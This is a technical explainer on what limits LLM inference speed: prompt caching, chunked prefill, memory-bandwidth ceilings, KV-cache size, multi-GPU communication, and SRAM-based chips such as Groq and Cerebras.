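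The server can reuse the cache only up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. A new timestamp at the top of a prompt therefore makes the server process everything again, while one at the end adds almost no work. Changing the list of available tools or summarising old messages also invalidates the cache from that point on. Caching too much can also increase the wait. When Lumer and colleagues let GPT-4o's service cache entire conversations, TTFT rose by 8.8%, probably because the service spent time storing material it would not reuse.

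Cached text also expires. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the TraceLab records that the server still had 96% of the average prompt in its cache when less than a minute had passed since the previous step, but only 17% after more than an hour. People who return to a long conversation after a break are therefore likely to wait longer than an agent that works continuously.

Bursts of traffic can empty the cache even sooner. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) explains that running requests share memory with the caches of idle conversations, so the server deletes those caches when it needs space. When the conversations resume, the server has to prefill them from the beginning, which adds work while it may still be busy. At the speeds measured for an 8-billion-parameter model on an AMD MI300X chip, prefilling a 30,000-token conversation would take 2.3 to 3 seconds, compared with less than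 0.1 seconds for the roughly 350 tokens an agent typically adds.

With several machines, the operator also has to choose between sending a request to the one with the shortest queue and sending it to one that has already cached the request's text. Nixon and colleagues found that under heavy load the platform spread a user's requests across many machines, which then stored copies of the same text and had less room for other users' text. Distance creates a similar problem. *KVCompass* (2026) replayed six sets of production requests with simulated user locations and found that 10% to 78% of reusable prefixes were available only in another region when a request arrived.

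Sharing a cache between customers would produce more matches, but it can reveal what they have written. An attacker can infer from a fast response that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) detected caches shared across customers at 7 of 17 providers in late 2024, and at least five providers made changes after learning of the results. Separating customers' caches may slow responses only slightly, since *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) found few matches between different users at a large cloud provider.

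### Chunked prefill and separate machines

A long prefill also interrupts responses already in progress. Agrawal and colleagues recorded pauses of several seconds in vLLM while the chips processed new prompts. They proposed chunked prefill, which splits a prompt into pieces and processes each one alongside the next tokens of ongoing responses. Within the same latency limits, it handled 2.6 times as many requests as vLLM did at the time on Mistral-7B, and up to 5.6 times as many on the much larger Falcon-180B.

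However, the user with the long prompt may wait longer, because the pieces share the chips with other users' decoding. Small pieces also use the chips less efficiently. In *SARATHI* (2023), 256-token pieces reduced peak prefill throughput by 12.5% for a 13-billion-parameter model. For each piece, the chips must also reread the KV cache of the pieces before it, so this overhead grows quickly for very long prompts.

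Running prefill and decode on separate machines removes the interference. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, a GPU doing both jobs for a 13-billion-parameter model handled 1.6 requests per second within the latency limits. A GPU doing only prefill handled 5.6, and one doing only decode handled 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU could therefore serve 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice as many as a GPU doing both jobs. Across their tests, the complete system served up to 7.4 times as many requests as existing systems, with more than 90% of requests within the limits.

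The prefill machine has to send its KV cache to the decode machine over a fast connection. A 512-token prompt to a 66-billion-parameter model produced a 1.13-gigabyte cache. A burst of requests could overwhelm the decode machine's memory, so Zhong and colleagues' system leaves each cache on the prefill machine until the decode machine is ready for it.

The split between prefill and decode machines must also suit the traffic. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* reports that, for reasoning models, pairing one prefill worker with one decode worker performed worse than a shared setup. These models generate so much text that the decode worker became the bottleneck while the prefill worker was largely idle.

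### Cheaper attention

For long prompts that are new to the server, developers can reduce computation with sparse attention, which lets each token attend to only some earlier tokens. *Prefilling-dLLM v2* (2026) measured a prefill time of 22.3 seconds for 128,000 tokens with full attention and 7.3 seconds with a sparse method. The test used a diffusion language model, which fills in several missing tokens at once, so the size of the gain may differ for ordinary models.

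Other models keep full attention in only some of their layers. Epoch AI notes that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use it in one layer out of four, which cuts the quadratic part of the work to a quarter. In the 70-billion-parameter example, that would remove about two-thirds of the prefill arithmetic at a million tokens but only 6% at 10,000, even if the replacement layers required no computation.

Compressing the KV cache helps less with the initial wait than with decoding. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a smaller summary of each token's keys and values. This greatly reduces the data the model reads during decoding, but the amount of arithmetic in attention still grows with the square of the prompt length.

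## Memory bandwidth and the speed of a single stream

Once the first token has arrived, output speed depends on how quickly the chips can finish one decode pass and start the next. In every pass they have to read the model's weights again, because the weights are far too large for the small, fast memory inside a processor. A data-centre GPU keeps them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. For a request that has the machine to itself and receives one token per pass, this sets an upper limit:

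output speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each has 140 gigabytes of weights, and ordinary decoding reads all of them for each token. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 42 milliseconds, which limits a single stream to about 24 tokens per second. At the chip's peak rate, the arithmetic for a token would take only 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. Speculative decoding raises the limit by reading the weights once for several tokens.

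The model doesn't fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, so it has to be split across several chips, and their combined bandwidth sets the limit. Two H100s that each read half the weights at the same time could reach 48 tokens per second, and eight could reach 191, ignoring the time they spend exchanging results.

Providers batch requests to use the idle arithmetic units. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, but decoding with 16-bit weights needs only one operation per byte for each request. Without KV caches to read, about 300 requests could share each read of the weights before arithmetic became the bottleneck.

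Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculated the ceiling for a range of devices. The results for four of them appear below, in tokens per second for one user.

| Device | Bandwidth | 70 billion parameters, 16 bits | 70 billion, 4 bits | 8 billion, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 24 | 96 | 838 |
| H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 34 | 137 | 1,200 |
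| B200 | 8.0 TB/s | 57 | 229 | 2,000 |
| Flagship phone | 0.077 TB/s | does not fit | does not fit | 19 |

The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but its memory bandwidth is 43% higher, which raises the ceiling on single-stream speed by the same proportion. Quantization has a larger effect. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model to 35 gigabytes and quadruples its ceiling on every chip, about the same gain as moving from NVIDIA's A100 to the B200, two generations later.

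### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has blocks of parameters, called experts, that it can skip. When serving one user, the chips read only the active parameters for each token, which for DeepSeek-V4-Pro occupy 24.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Together, the eight GB200 chips from the prefill example can read 64 terabytes per second, which limits the speed to about 2,600 tokens per second.

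Different users' requests activate different experts, so with a large batch the chips read nearly all 800 gigabytes of the model in each pass, and the ceiling for each user drops to 80 tokens per second. This helps explain why the number of active parameters alone did not predict the model's speed well.

A batch doesn't have to be very large to use most of a model's experts. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (Poperszky, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which selects 8 of 128 experts for each token. If every request chose its experts at random, a batch of n requests would use a share of 1 − (15/16)ⁿ of them, which is 6% for one request, 40% for eight and 87% for 32. Real requests favour some experts over others, so the true shares are probably somewhat lower.

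Published maximum speeds for these models depend on whether the calculation assumes that the chips read every parameter for each token. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a theoretical study from NVIDIA, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated 52 tokens per second for a single user of DeepSeek-V3 on eight chips, each with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The chips could reach roughly that speed if they read all 671 billion parameters for every token, so the figure understates what a single user could get.

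### The KV cache at long context

Each pass also reads the KV cache of every request in the batch. Its size is

cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 covers keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and its attention heads share eight sets of keys and values per layer, each with 128 numbers per token. At 16 bits, every token of context adds 328 kilobytes. A context of 4,096 tokens takes 1.3 gigabytes and one of 131,072 tokens takes 42.9.

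The table applies the formula to this model at the bandwidth of one H100, with the cache at 16 bits throughout. It does not account for whether everything would fit in memory.

| Weights | Users | Context per user | Bytes read per pass | Ceiling per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 | 4,096 tokens | 141 GB | 24 tokens/s |
| 16 bits | 1 | 131,072 tokens | 183 GB | 18 tokens/s |
| 4 bits | 1 | 4,096 tokens | 36 GB | 92 tokens/s |
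| 4 bits | 1 | 131,072 tokens | 78 GB | 43 tokens/s |
| 16 bits | 8 | 4,096 tokens | 151 GB | 22 tokens/s |
| 16 bits | 8 | 131,072 tokens | 484 GB | 7 tokens/s |

The long context lowers the maximum speed by 23% with 16-bit weights but by more than half with 4-bit weights, because the cache is larger than the 4-bit weights. Providers can recover some of the loss by quantizing the cache too.

Long contexts also reduce the benefit of batching. When contexts are short, eight users can share the chip with almost no loss of speed, because the weights make up nearly all the memory traffic. Each long context adds 43 gigabytes of key-value cache that other users can't share. Serving eight such users still triples total throughput compared with serving one, but each stream runs at little more than a third of the single-user speed.

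Model designers have therefore worked to shrink the cache. Llama 2 7B, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, would need a 68.7-gigabyte cache at 131,072 tokens, five times the size of its weights. Llama 3 8B shares keys and values between heads and needs 17.2 gigabytes. According to Patel and Singh, multi-head latent attention, which Kimi K2.6 uses to compress the cache, makes it roughly ten times smaller than it would be if each head had its own keys and values.

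### Measured speed on four GPUs

All of these figures are upper limits. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, May 2026) tested how close real chips come to them by timing single requests on four NVIDIA GPUs, from the small L4 to the H100. It covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 16-bit weights and contexts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Each result is the median of 30 decode steps. The results below are for Qwen-2.5-7B at the shortest context, with speeds converted from milliseconds per token.

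| GPU | Bandwidth | Ceiling | Measured speed | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 0.30 TB/s | 20 tokens/s | 16 tokens/s | 81% |
| L40S | 0.86 TB/s | 56 tokens/s | 41 tokens/s | 72% |
| A100 | 2.04 TB/s | 133 tokens/s | 41 tokens/s | 31% |
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 218 tokens/s | 59 tokens/s | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the memory bandwidth of the L4 but generated tokens only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 was barely faster than the L40S despite having more than twice the bandwidth.

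Chen attributes the gap to the CPU, the general-purpose processor that directs the GPU. For each token of Qwen-2.5-7B, the CPU launches roughly 280 small operations on the GPU, and faster GPU memory doesn't shorten the launches. The L4 takes long enough on each operation for the CPU to prepare the next one, but the H100 finishes so quickly that it has to wait for the CPU.

Chen tested this with CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the whole sequence of operations and replays it with one command. If launches were the cause, the feature should speed up the H100 and do little for the L4. Chen decided in advance that a gain below about 15% on the H100, or above 15% on the L4, would count against the explanation. Across ten sessions, the H100's average time per token fell from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds, a speedup of 26%, while the L4 sped up by 3%.

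Launch overhead does slow fast chips, but it accounts for only about 30% of the H100's gap. Reading the weights and cache should take 4.58 milliseconds, and with launch overhead removed the chip still took 7.2 milliseconds longer than that. One of Chen's diagrams shows a launch time of 11 milliseconds per token, which is hard to reconcile with a saving of 3 milliseconds. The tests ran general-purpose PyTorch code on rented cloud machines, and better-tuned serving software might close more of the gap.

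A more realistic formula adds a term for everything that faster memory doesn't improve:

time per token ≈ bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth + fixed overhead

If the H100's remaining 7.2 milliseconds are fixed, doubling its bandwidth would make this model only 24% faster. Epoch AI's rule for GPU inference, which also accounts for delays between chips, gives 26%. The simple ceiling is therefore most useful for slow memory and large models. For small models on fast chips, it can be too high by a factor of three or four.

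Launch overhead takes up a smaller share of the time in larger models, because the bytes they read grow faster than the number of launches. At about ten launches per layer, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers needs nearly three times as many launches as Qwen-2.5-7B but reads nine times as many bytes. Splitting the model across eight chips raises that share again, because each chip reads only 17.5 gigabytes per token but still runs all 80 layers. Batching reduces the overhead per request, because one launch serves every request in the batch. With four requests at once on the H100, CUDA Graphs saved only about a tenth of the time.

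Long contexts slowed the chips by more than the extra bytes would suggest. For Mistral-7B on the L4, lengthening the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens should have added 6 milliseconds per token, but it added 90. Chen points to the computation that attention requires, which the bandwidth ceiling leaves out. Software that copies the cache unnecessarily could have the same effect.

Quantization also gave a smaller speedup than expected in two of three tests on the L4. Four-bit weights should have made Qwen-2.5-7B nearly four times as fast. With the library bitsandbytes, time per token fell only from 62.3 to 59.4 milliseconds, because the software expands the weights to 16 bits before multiplying. Another program, tuned for an older generation of chips, took 45.2 milliseconds. ExLlamaV2, tuned for the L4's generation, took 17.4 milliseconds, which made the model 3.6 times as fast. Chen didn't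 report how much accuracy each version lost.

### Bandwidth, arithmetic and model size

Engineers have long expected arithmetic speed to grow faster than memory speed, a problem they call the memory wall. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) describes it as an increasingly dominant bottleneck for AI. According to Patel and Singh, bandwidth per chip grew fourfold between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024, while 16-bit arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold. That is 41% per year for bandwidth and 64% for arithmetic.

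All of that divergence came in the first half of the period. The A100 could perform 156 operations in the time it took to read one byte, compared with 296 for the H100 and 281 for the B200. Memory bandwidth has therefore grown about as fast as compute since 2022, at least at 16 bits. It may grow faster than compute in the next generation, since Davies and colleagues assume 18 terabytes per second for a chip with HBM4, the successor to the B200's memory. That would raise the maximum speed of the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits from 57 to 129 tokens per second.

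The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips is growing much faster than bandwidth per chip. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year. It also found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, but that rate isn't comparable because it tracks new sales rather than an accumulated total. More chips speed up a single stream only if a provider spreads the model over more of them.

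The effect of model size on speed depends on whether a user is served alone or in a batch. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, which meant reading 350 gigabytes at 16 bits. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads 24.5 gigabytes for a lone user, a fourteenth as much, but 800 gigabytes for a large batch, more than twice as much. Bandwidth per chip increased fourfold from the A100 to the B200. Between GPT-3 on A100s and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same number of B200s, the ceiling on speed therefore rose about 57-fold for a lone user but less than doubled for a user in a large batch. Most customers are served in a batch, so this may be one reason the default speeds of leading models have changed so little.

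### Phones and laptops

A phone or laptop usually serves one person, so batching can't make up for slow memory. Patel and Singh put the memory bandwidth of a flagship phone at about 77 gigabytes per second, roughly a fortieth of an H100's. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits occupies 4 gigabytes, which limits it to 19 tokens per second on that phone. They write that current phones reach about this speed, but they cite no measurements.

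Phone makers advertise how many operations per second their AI processors can perform. This matters for prefill but doesn't raise the decode ceiling, which is higher for smaller models. By 2026, flagship phones could run models with up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits, for which the same memory allows 38 tokens per second. Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters and stores many of them in fewer than 4 bits.

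On phones, memory capacity is often a tighter limit than bandwidth. Many phones have less than 10 gigabytes of memory, which the model shares with the operating system and other apps. The KV cache of Llama 3 8B takes half a gigabyte at 4,096 tokens and lowers the maximum speed from 19 to 17 tokens per second. At 131,072 tokens it would take 17 gigabytes, more than these phones have.

Memory bandwidth also limits generation speed on ordinary computers. Poperszky estimates that a modern desktop or server CPU performs about a trillion operations per second but reads only about 50 gigabytes per second from main memory. That bandwidth allows about 12 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. On a rented server without a GPU, the program llama.cpp generated 4.75 tokens per second with a dense model of about 30 billion parameters.

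A separate graphics card is much faster. The RTX 3090, a card for gaming PCs, reads 936 gigabytes per second. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 63% of the ceiling on this card. The share for a single request may be lower, since the tests included batches and the ceiling assumes one request at a time.

Mixture-of-experts models suit computers with plenty of memory but little bandwidth, because generating each token for a single user requires reading only the active parameters. At 4 bits, Gemma 4 26B-A4B needs about 13 gigabytes of memory but reads only about 2 gigabytes per token. With a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second, it can generate at most about 25 tokens per second, compared with 4 for a dense model of the same total size. Phones can't yet benefit in the same way. Patel and Singh found no mixture-of-experts model practical within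 8 gigabytes of memory and a phone's power budget.

At 19 tokens per second, a phone generates a direct answer faster than most people read. At that speed, a reasoning model that wrote 1,000 thinking tokens first would make the reader wait 53 seconds.

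## Spreading one model over many chips

Splitting a model over more chips can make it faster because each chip reads fewer weights for every token. But the chips also have to combine their results several times in each layer, which can take longer with more chips. Past a certain number, adding another chip may slow the model down.

### How chips share a layer

Each layer of a model multiplies the numbers that represent each token by several large tables of weights, called matrices. In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of every matrix and computes part of each result. The chips then perform an all-reduce, an exchange that adds up the partial results and gives every chip the total. They can't start the next multiplication until the exchange finishes.

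A provider can instead give each chip several whole layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. The chips then need to communicate less, but each token has to pass through them one after another. As Davies and colleagues note, pipeline parallelism lets a system hold larger models and serve more users, but it doesn't make any one response faster.

The amount of data the chips exchange depends on how engineers cut up the matrices. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) worked this out for Google's TPU chips in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*. If engineers cut each matrix in one direction only, the time spent sending data stays about the same however many chips they use. If they cut it in both directions, the chips form a grid, and each exchange involves only one row or column, or about √N of N chips. With more than 16 chips, this usually takes less time than cutting in one direction.

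When a provider serves few requests at once, the messages between chips are small. A vector of 8,192 numbers, the width of Llama 3 70B, takes up 16 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. Epoch AI estimates that link capacity becomes the main limit only when messages exceed about 10 megabytes. Below that size, fixed delays account for most of the communication time.

### The fastest number of GPUs

Epoch AI's simplest model of inference speed ignores link capacity and the KV cache, and adds up the remaining two parts:

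time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × exchange time + read time on one GPU ÷ number of GPUs

The exchange time follows from treating the GPUs as a ring. With R GPUs, adding up the partial results takes R − 1 hops around the ring, and sending the totals to every GPU takes another R − 1. If R is √N and each hop takes 1 microsecond, one exchange takes 2 × (√N − 1) microseconds.

Each of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers needs four exchanges: one after computing the queries, keys and values for attention, one after attention's final multiplication, and one after each of the two multiplications in the feedforward block, the other half of the layer. That makes 320 exchanges per token. Reading the weights takes one H100 42.4 milliseconds at the bandwidth Epoch AI assumes, 3.3 terabytes per second. In milliseconds, the formula becomes

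time per token = 0.64 × (√N − 1) + 42.4 ÷ N

| GPUs | Exchanges | Reading | Total | Output speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 tokens/s |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 tokens/s |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 2.7 ms | 4.6 ms | 219 tokens/s |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 tokens/s |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 5.1 ms | 194 tokens/s |
| 256 | 9.6 ms | 0.2 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 tokens/s |

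Adding one GPU to N others increases communication time by about 0.32 ÷ √N milliseconds and cuts reading time by about 42.4 ÷ N² milliseconds. The model runs fastest when the two are equal, at N^(3/2) = 42.4 ÷ 0.32 = 133, or N = 26.

The same steps work for any dense model. Let M be the read time on one GPU, and let C be the number of layers times the exchanges per layer times the time per hop. Then, as long as M is larger than C,

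fastest number of GPUs = (M ÷ C)^(2/3)

minimum time per token = 3 × C^(2/3) × M^(1/3) − 2 × C

For Llama 3 70B, C is 0.32 milliseconds and the minimum time is 4.3 milliseconds. Epoch AI gives a maximum speed of 234 tokens per second, which differs from the table only because of rounding. Using the same method, it gets 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B on 11 GPUs and 148 for GPT-3 on 42 GPUs.

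Speed rises slowly as it nears its maximum at 26 GPUs. Sixteen GPUs reach 93% of that maximum, so a provider that cares about cost would use well under 26. Artificial Analysis measured 150 tokens per second in 2024, about 64% of the maximum.

### Size, depth and bandwidth

In dense models, the number of layers tends to grow with the fourth root of the parameter count. In the formula for minimum time, the C term then grows with the sixth root of the parameter count and the M term with the cube root. Together they make the time per token grow with the square root of the parameter count, which is the basis for Epoch AI's rule for dense models.

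Google's PaLM models fairly closely fit the rule that time per token grows with the square root of parameter count. Epoch AI takes the best times from Pope and colleagues' data as 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Scaling up from the smallest model, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Pope and colleagues had already estimated a roughly square-root relationship. However, two low-latency setups that they describe in detail took 11.4 milliseconds for the 62-billion model and 28.4 for the largest, a ratio of 2.5 where the rule predicts 3. The rule is useful for rough comparisons, but Epoch AI warns that it leaves out several effects that seem to cancel each other out.

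Reading the weights took only a small part of the largest model's time. Its 540 gigabytes of 8-bit weights were spread over 64 chips, each with 1.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so reading them should have taken about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for the batch of 64 requests should have taken about 4 milliseconds. That leaves more than 17 of the 28.4 milliseconds for communication and other overheads.

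The time per token depends on a model's shape as well as its size. Doubling the number of layers doubles both the parameters to be read and the number of exchanges between chips, so each token takes twice as long. Doubling the parameters by widening the layers makes each token take only about 26% longer, because the number of exchanges stays the same.

Developers can also remove exchanges from each layer. PaLM runs attention and the feedforward block side by side, which can halve the number of exchanges. Pope and colleagues found that the usual sequential design made PaLM 540B 14% slower per token with a batch of 512 requests. Arithmetic takes up less of the time in a small batch, so the difference could be larger there.

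Doubling memory bandwidth shortens the minimum time per token by only about 20%. It halves the read time on a given number of GPUs, but the best setup then uses fewer GPUs, and exchanges between them still take most of the time. Halving the time per hop would save about 37%. Quantization has a similarly limited effect when a provider can use any number of GPUs. In Epoch AI's estimates for setups that balance speed and cost, going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights speeds up Llama 3 70B from 83 to 122 tokens per second, although the same change quadruples the maximum speed on a fixed set of chips.

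These results apply to short prompts. With long contexts, extra bandwidth helps more because of the KV cache.

### Adding the delays of real software

Epoch AI's fuller model includes the KV cache, the capacity of the links and the time to launch each operation. It also replaces the one-microsecond hops with delays from the code of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. Every exchange then takes at least 6.8 microseconds, however few GPUs are involved. Over 320 exchanges this adds up to 2.2 milliseconds, which by itself would limit Llama 3 70B to about 460 tokens per second.

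With 8-bit weights, the model's maximum speed comes out at 105 tokens per second on V100s, 132 on A100s and 152 on H100s, three successive generations of NVIDIA GPU. Memory bandwidth rose by 64% between the A100 and the H100, but maximum speed rose by only 15%. Newer GPUs reduced the number of chips needed much more than they raised speed. The fastest setup takes 102 V100s but only 24 H100s. At a fixed cost per token, speed rose by about 25% with each generation.

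Both versions of the model may underestimate speed because they don't account for GPUs loading the next layer's weights into the small, fast memory on the chip while they wait for an exchange. Epoch AI calculates that 35 GPUs would together have enough of this memory to hold a whole layer of Llama 2 70B. It left out this overlap because it considered the growth in exchange time as GPUs are added far more important.

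### NVIDIA's higher estimate

Davies and colleagues predict much higher speeds with a model they call LIMINAL. They calculate that 128 chips with HBM3e, the memory in recent data-centre GPUs, could serve Llama 3.1 405B to a single user at 776 tokens per second with a context of about 4,000 tokens, and at 743 tokens per second with a context of about 128,000. Eight such chips would reach 86 tokens per second.

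Their formula also adds communication time to the larger of read time and arithmetic time. The main difference is that they assume each exchange takes a fixed 1.5 microseconds for any group of more than 16 chips, so more chips always help. They assume the 128-chip limit separately, arguing that larger groups would add too much delay.

The next table applies both sets of assumptions to Llama 3.1 405B with 8-bit weights, on chips with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The figures for Epoch AI's simple model and the last two rows are calculations from the published formulas.

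| | Epoch AI's simple model | LIMINAL |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per layer | 4 | 3 |
| Number of chips | 34, the fastest | 128, the limit |
| Time per exchange at that size | 9.7 microseconds | 1.5 microseconds |
| Output speed | 127 tokens/s | 776 tokens/s |
| Gain from doubling bandwidth | 30% | 39% |
| Gain from halving exchange time | 55% | 28% |

This explains why the two studies reach different conclusions about what to improve. In Epoch AI's model, slow exchanges keep the number of chips low and take up most of the time. In LIMINAL, exchanges take less than half the time even on 128 chips, so faster memory still helps a good deal. Davies and colleagues found that 128 chips with exchanges as slow as 10 microseconds would outperform eight chips with exchanges of 0.2 microseconds.

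They expect future memory to allow 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for one user, even with long contexts. In their summary, they attribute a roughly threefold speedup to a fourfold increase in bandwidth, but for Llama 3.1 405B their formula gives a speedup of only about 1.7 times if each exchange still takes 1.5 microseconds. The model's 378 exchanges would then take 0.57 milliseconds per token, which limits it to about 1,760 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory. The upper part of their range therefore requires faster exchanges or a model with fewer layers. They conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter contexts or algorithms that produce more tokens in parallel.

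LIMINAL estimates how fast hardware could run with nearly perfect software. When Davies and colleagues compared it with a detailed simulator of a commercial chip, its predicted speeds were 1.6 to 2.3 times too high. On a real H100, one large multiplication took 736 microseconds instead of the predicted 146. Davies and colleagues attribute the gap to software, including the launch delays that Chen also measured on the H100.

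### Exchange times in a 2026 rack

Newer measurements favour LIMINAL's assumption about exchanges. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack whose fast internal network connects 72 GPUs. On four of those GPUs, NCCL's older ring method averaged 11.0 microseconds for small messages. Epoch AI's fuller formula gives 10.4 microseconds for four GPUs in one machine, so it described that software well.

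Shen and colleagues' new method took 2.37 microseconds. Each GPU sends its partial result directly to all the others instead of passing it around a ring. The receiving GPU can also detect from the data itself when it has arrived. Older methods used separate rounds of signals for this, each of which took more than a microsecond.

The shortest time the hardware allows for an exchange between GPUs is an estimated 1.4 microseconds: two round trips to a GPU's on-chip cache, at 0.306 microseconds each, and one transfer to another GPU, at 0.792. This limit doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, because in principle all the transfers can happen at once. With 64 GPUs and very small messages, the best methods took up to 2.4 microseconds, about 70% longer than the limit. Epoch AI's ring assumption gives 14 microseconds for a 64-GPU setup, even though only eight GPUs take part in each exchange.

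If exchanges stay this fast, the peak at 26 GPUs disappears. With 2.4 microseconds per exchange and the H100's memory bandwidth, Epoch AI's simple formula would give Llama 3 70B about 700 tokens per second on 64 GPUs instead of 194. LIMINAL's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B would fall by a fairly small amount, from 776 to about 610. Its assumption of 0.2 microseconds for groups of fewer than 16 chips is less realistic, because that is only a seventh of the limit measured on this rack.

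The hardware limit also supports the claim that 10,000 tokens per second needs new algorithms. Llama 3.1 405B would need 378 exchanges between chips per pass. At 1.4 microseconds each, these would limit it to about 1,900 tokens per second if each pass produced one token.

The gains measured in complete systems so far are much smaller. When Shen and colleagues added their method to vLLM, the time between tokens fell by 7–13% on four GPUs and 9–11% on eight. These tests used batches of eight requests with contexts of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. In a workload described in *flash-comm* (2026), all-reduces took 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds in each decode pass, so removing them would make that system only 13% faster.

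These results are consistent with the idea that communication limits the highest speeds. In Epoch AI's formula too, reading takes most of the time on a few GPUs, and communication takes the most time only when a provider spreads the model over many more chips. Shen and colleagues ran language models on at most eight GPUs, so the speeds calculated here for 64 and 128 chips remain untested.

### Models larger than a rack

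Communication is slower when a model needs several racks, because signals have to leave the fast network inside each rack, travel farther and pass through more switches. In Epoch AI's fuller model, each doubling of the number of machines in an exchange adds 10 microseconds. The fastest setup may therefore be the largest one that fits within a single fast network, which is 72 GPUs on the GB200 system.

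Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues examined a possible way past this limit in *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching for Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026). They emulated a network of 576 chips serving mixture-of-experts models with up to 5 trillion parameters. The largest model has 128 layers and, in one setup on 512 chips, needs four exchanges per layer plus one at the end, or 513 per token. If each exchange took 2.4 microseconds, the model could generate at most about 810 tokens per second unless it produced several tokens per pass.

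Their proposal relies on the same groups of chips communicating in the same order for every token. An operator could therefore set up direct optical connections once, when installing the model, and avoid several stages of electronic switching. In the emulation, this raised each user's output speed by up to 65%. The baseline was an electronic network whose upper links had only a quarter of the capacity of those below, so the gain over a better-equipped network could be smaller. Nobody has yet tested the design at this scale on real hardware. Several of the researchers work for Salience Labs, a company that develops optical switches.

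## Chips built for fast inference

A few companies build chips that avoid the HBM limit by keeping the whole model in SRAM, on-chip memory beside the arithmetic units. SRAM can be read many times faster than HBM but takes up a lot of silicon, so a model that fits on a few GPUs can need more than a thousand SRAM-based chips of ordinary size.

The two best-known designs come from Groq, whose technology NVIDIA now sells, and Cerebras. The table compares them with Rubin, NVIDIA's newest GPU. The figures for Rubin and the single Groq chip come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform*, and those for Cerebras come from a company announcement (Cerebras, 2026). The last column is memory size divided by bandwidth.

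| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 288 GB of HBM | 22 TB/s | 13 milliseconds |
| Groq 3, one chip | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 150 TB/s | 3.3 microseconds |
| Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips | 128 GB of SRAM | 40,000 TB/s | 3.2 microseconds |
| Cerebras WSE-3, one wafer | 44 GB of SRAM | 21,600 TB/s | 2.0 microseconds |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo, one wafer | 44 GB of SRAM | 43,200 TB/s | 1.0 microsecond |

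If a dense model filled a Rubin GPU's memory, the GPU could generate at most 76 tokens per second for one user. By the same calculation, the limit for a full LPX rack would be more than 300,000 tokens per second, but no system comes close to that. Once the weights are in SRAM, reading them takes almost no time, and most of the delay comes from passing results between chips and from one layer to the next.

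SRAM also saves energy. Patel and Singh cite estimates that reading off-chip memory takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as reading on-chip memory. Those estimates are for an older manufacturing process, so the ratio may differ on current chips.

### Groq's chip and the LPX rack

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's TPU chips, founded Groq, which published its chip design in 2020. In December 2025, NVIDIA licensed the technology and hired Ross and most of Groq's engineers in a $20 billion deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an annual chip conference. NVIDIA sells the third generation of the chip as the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), in racks called LPX.

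Each chip has no HBM and about 500 megabytes of SRAM, just over double the amount on Groq's first chip, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*. Over roughly the same period, the largest models of known size grew about ninefold, from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion.

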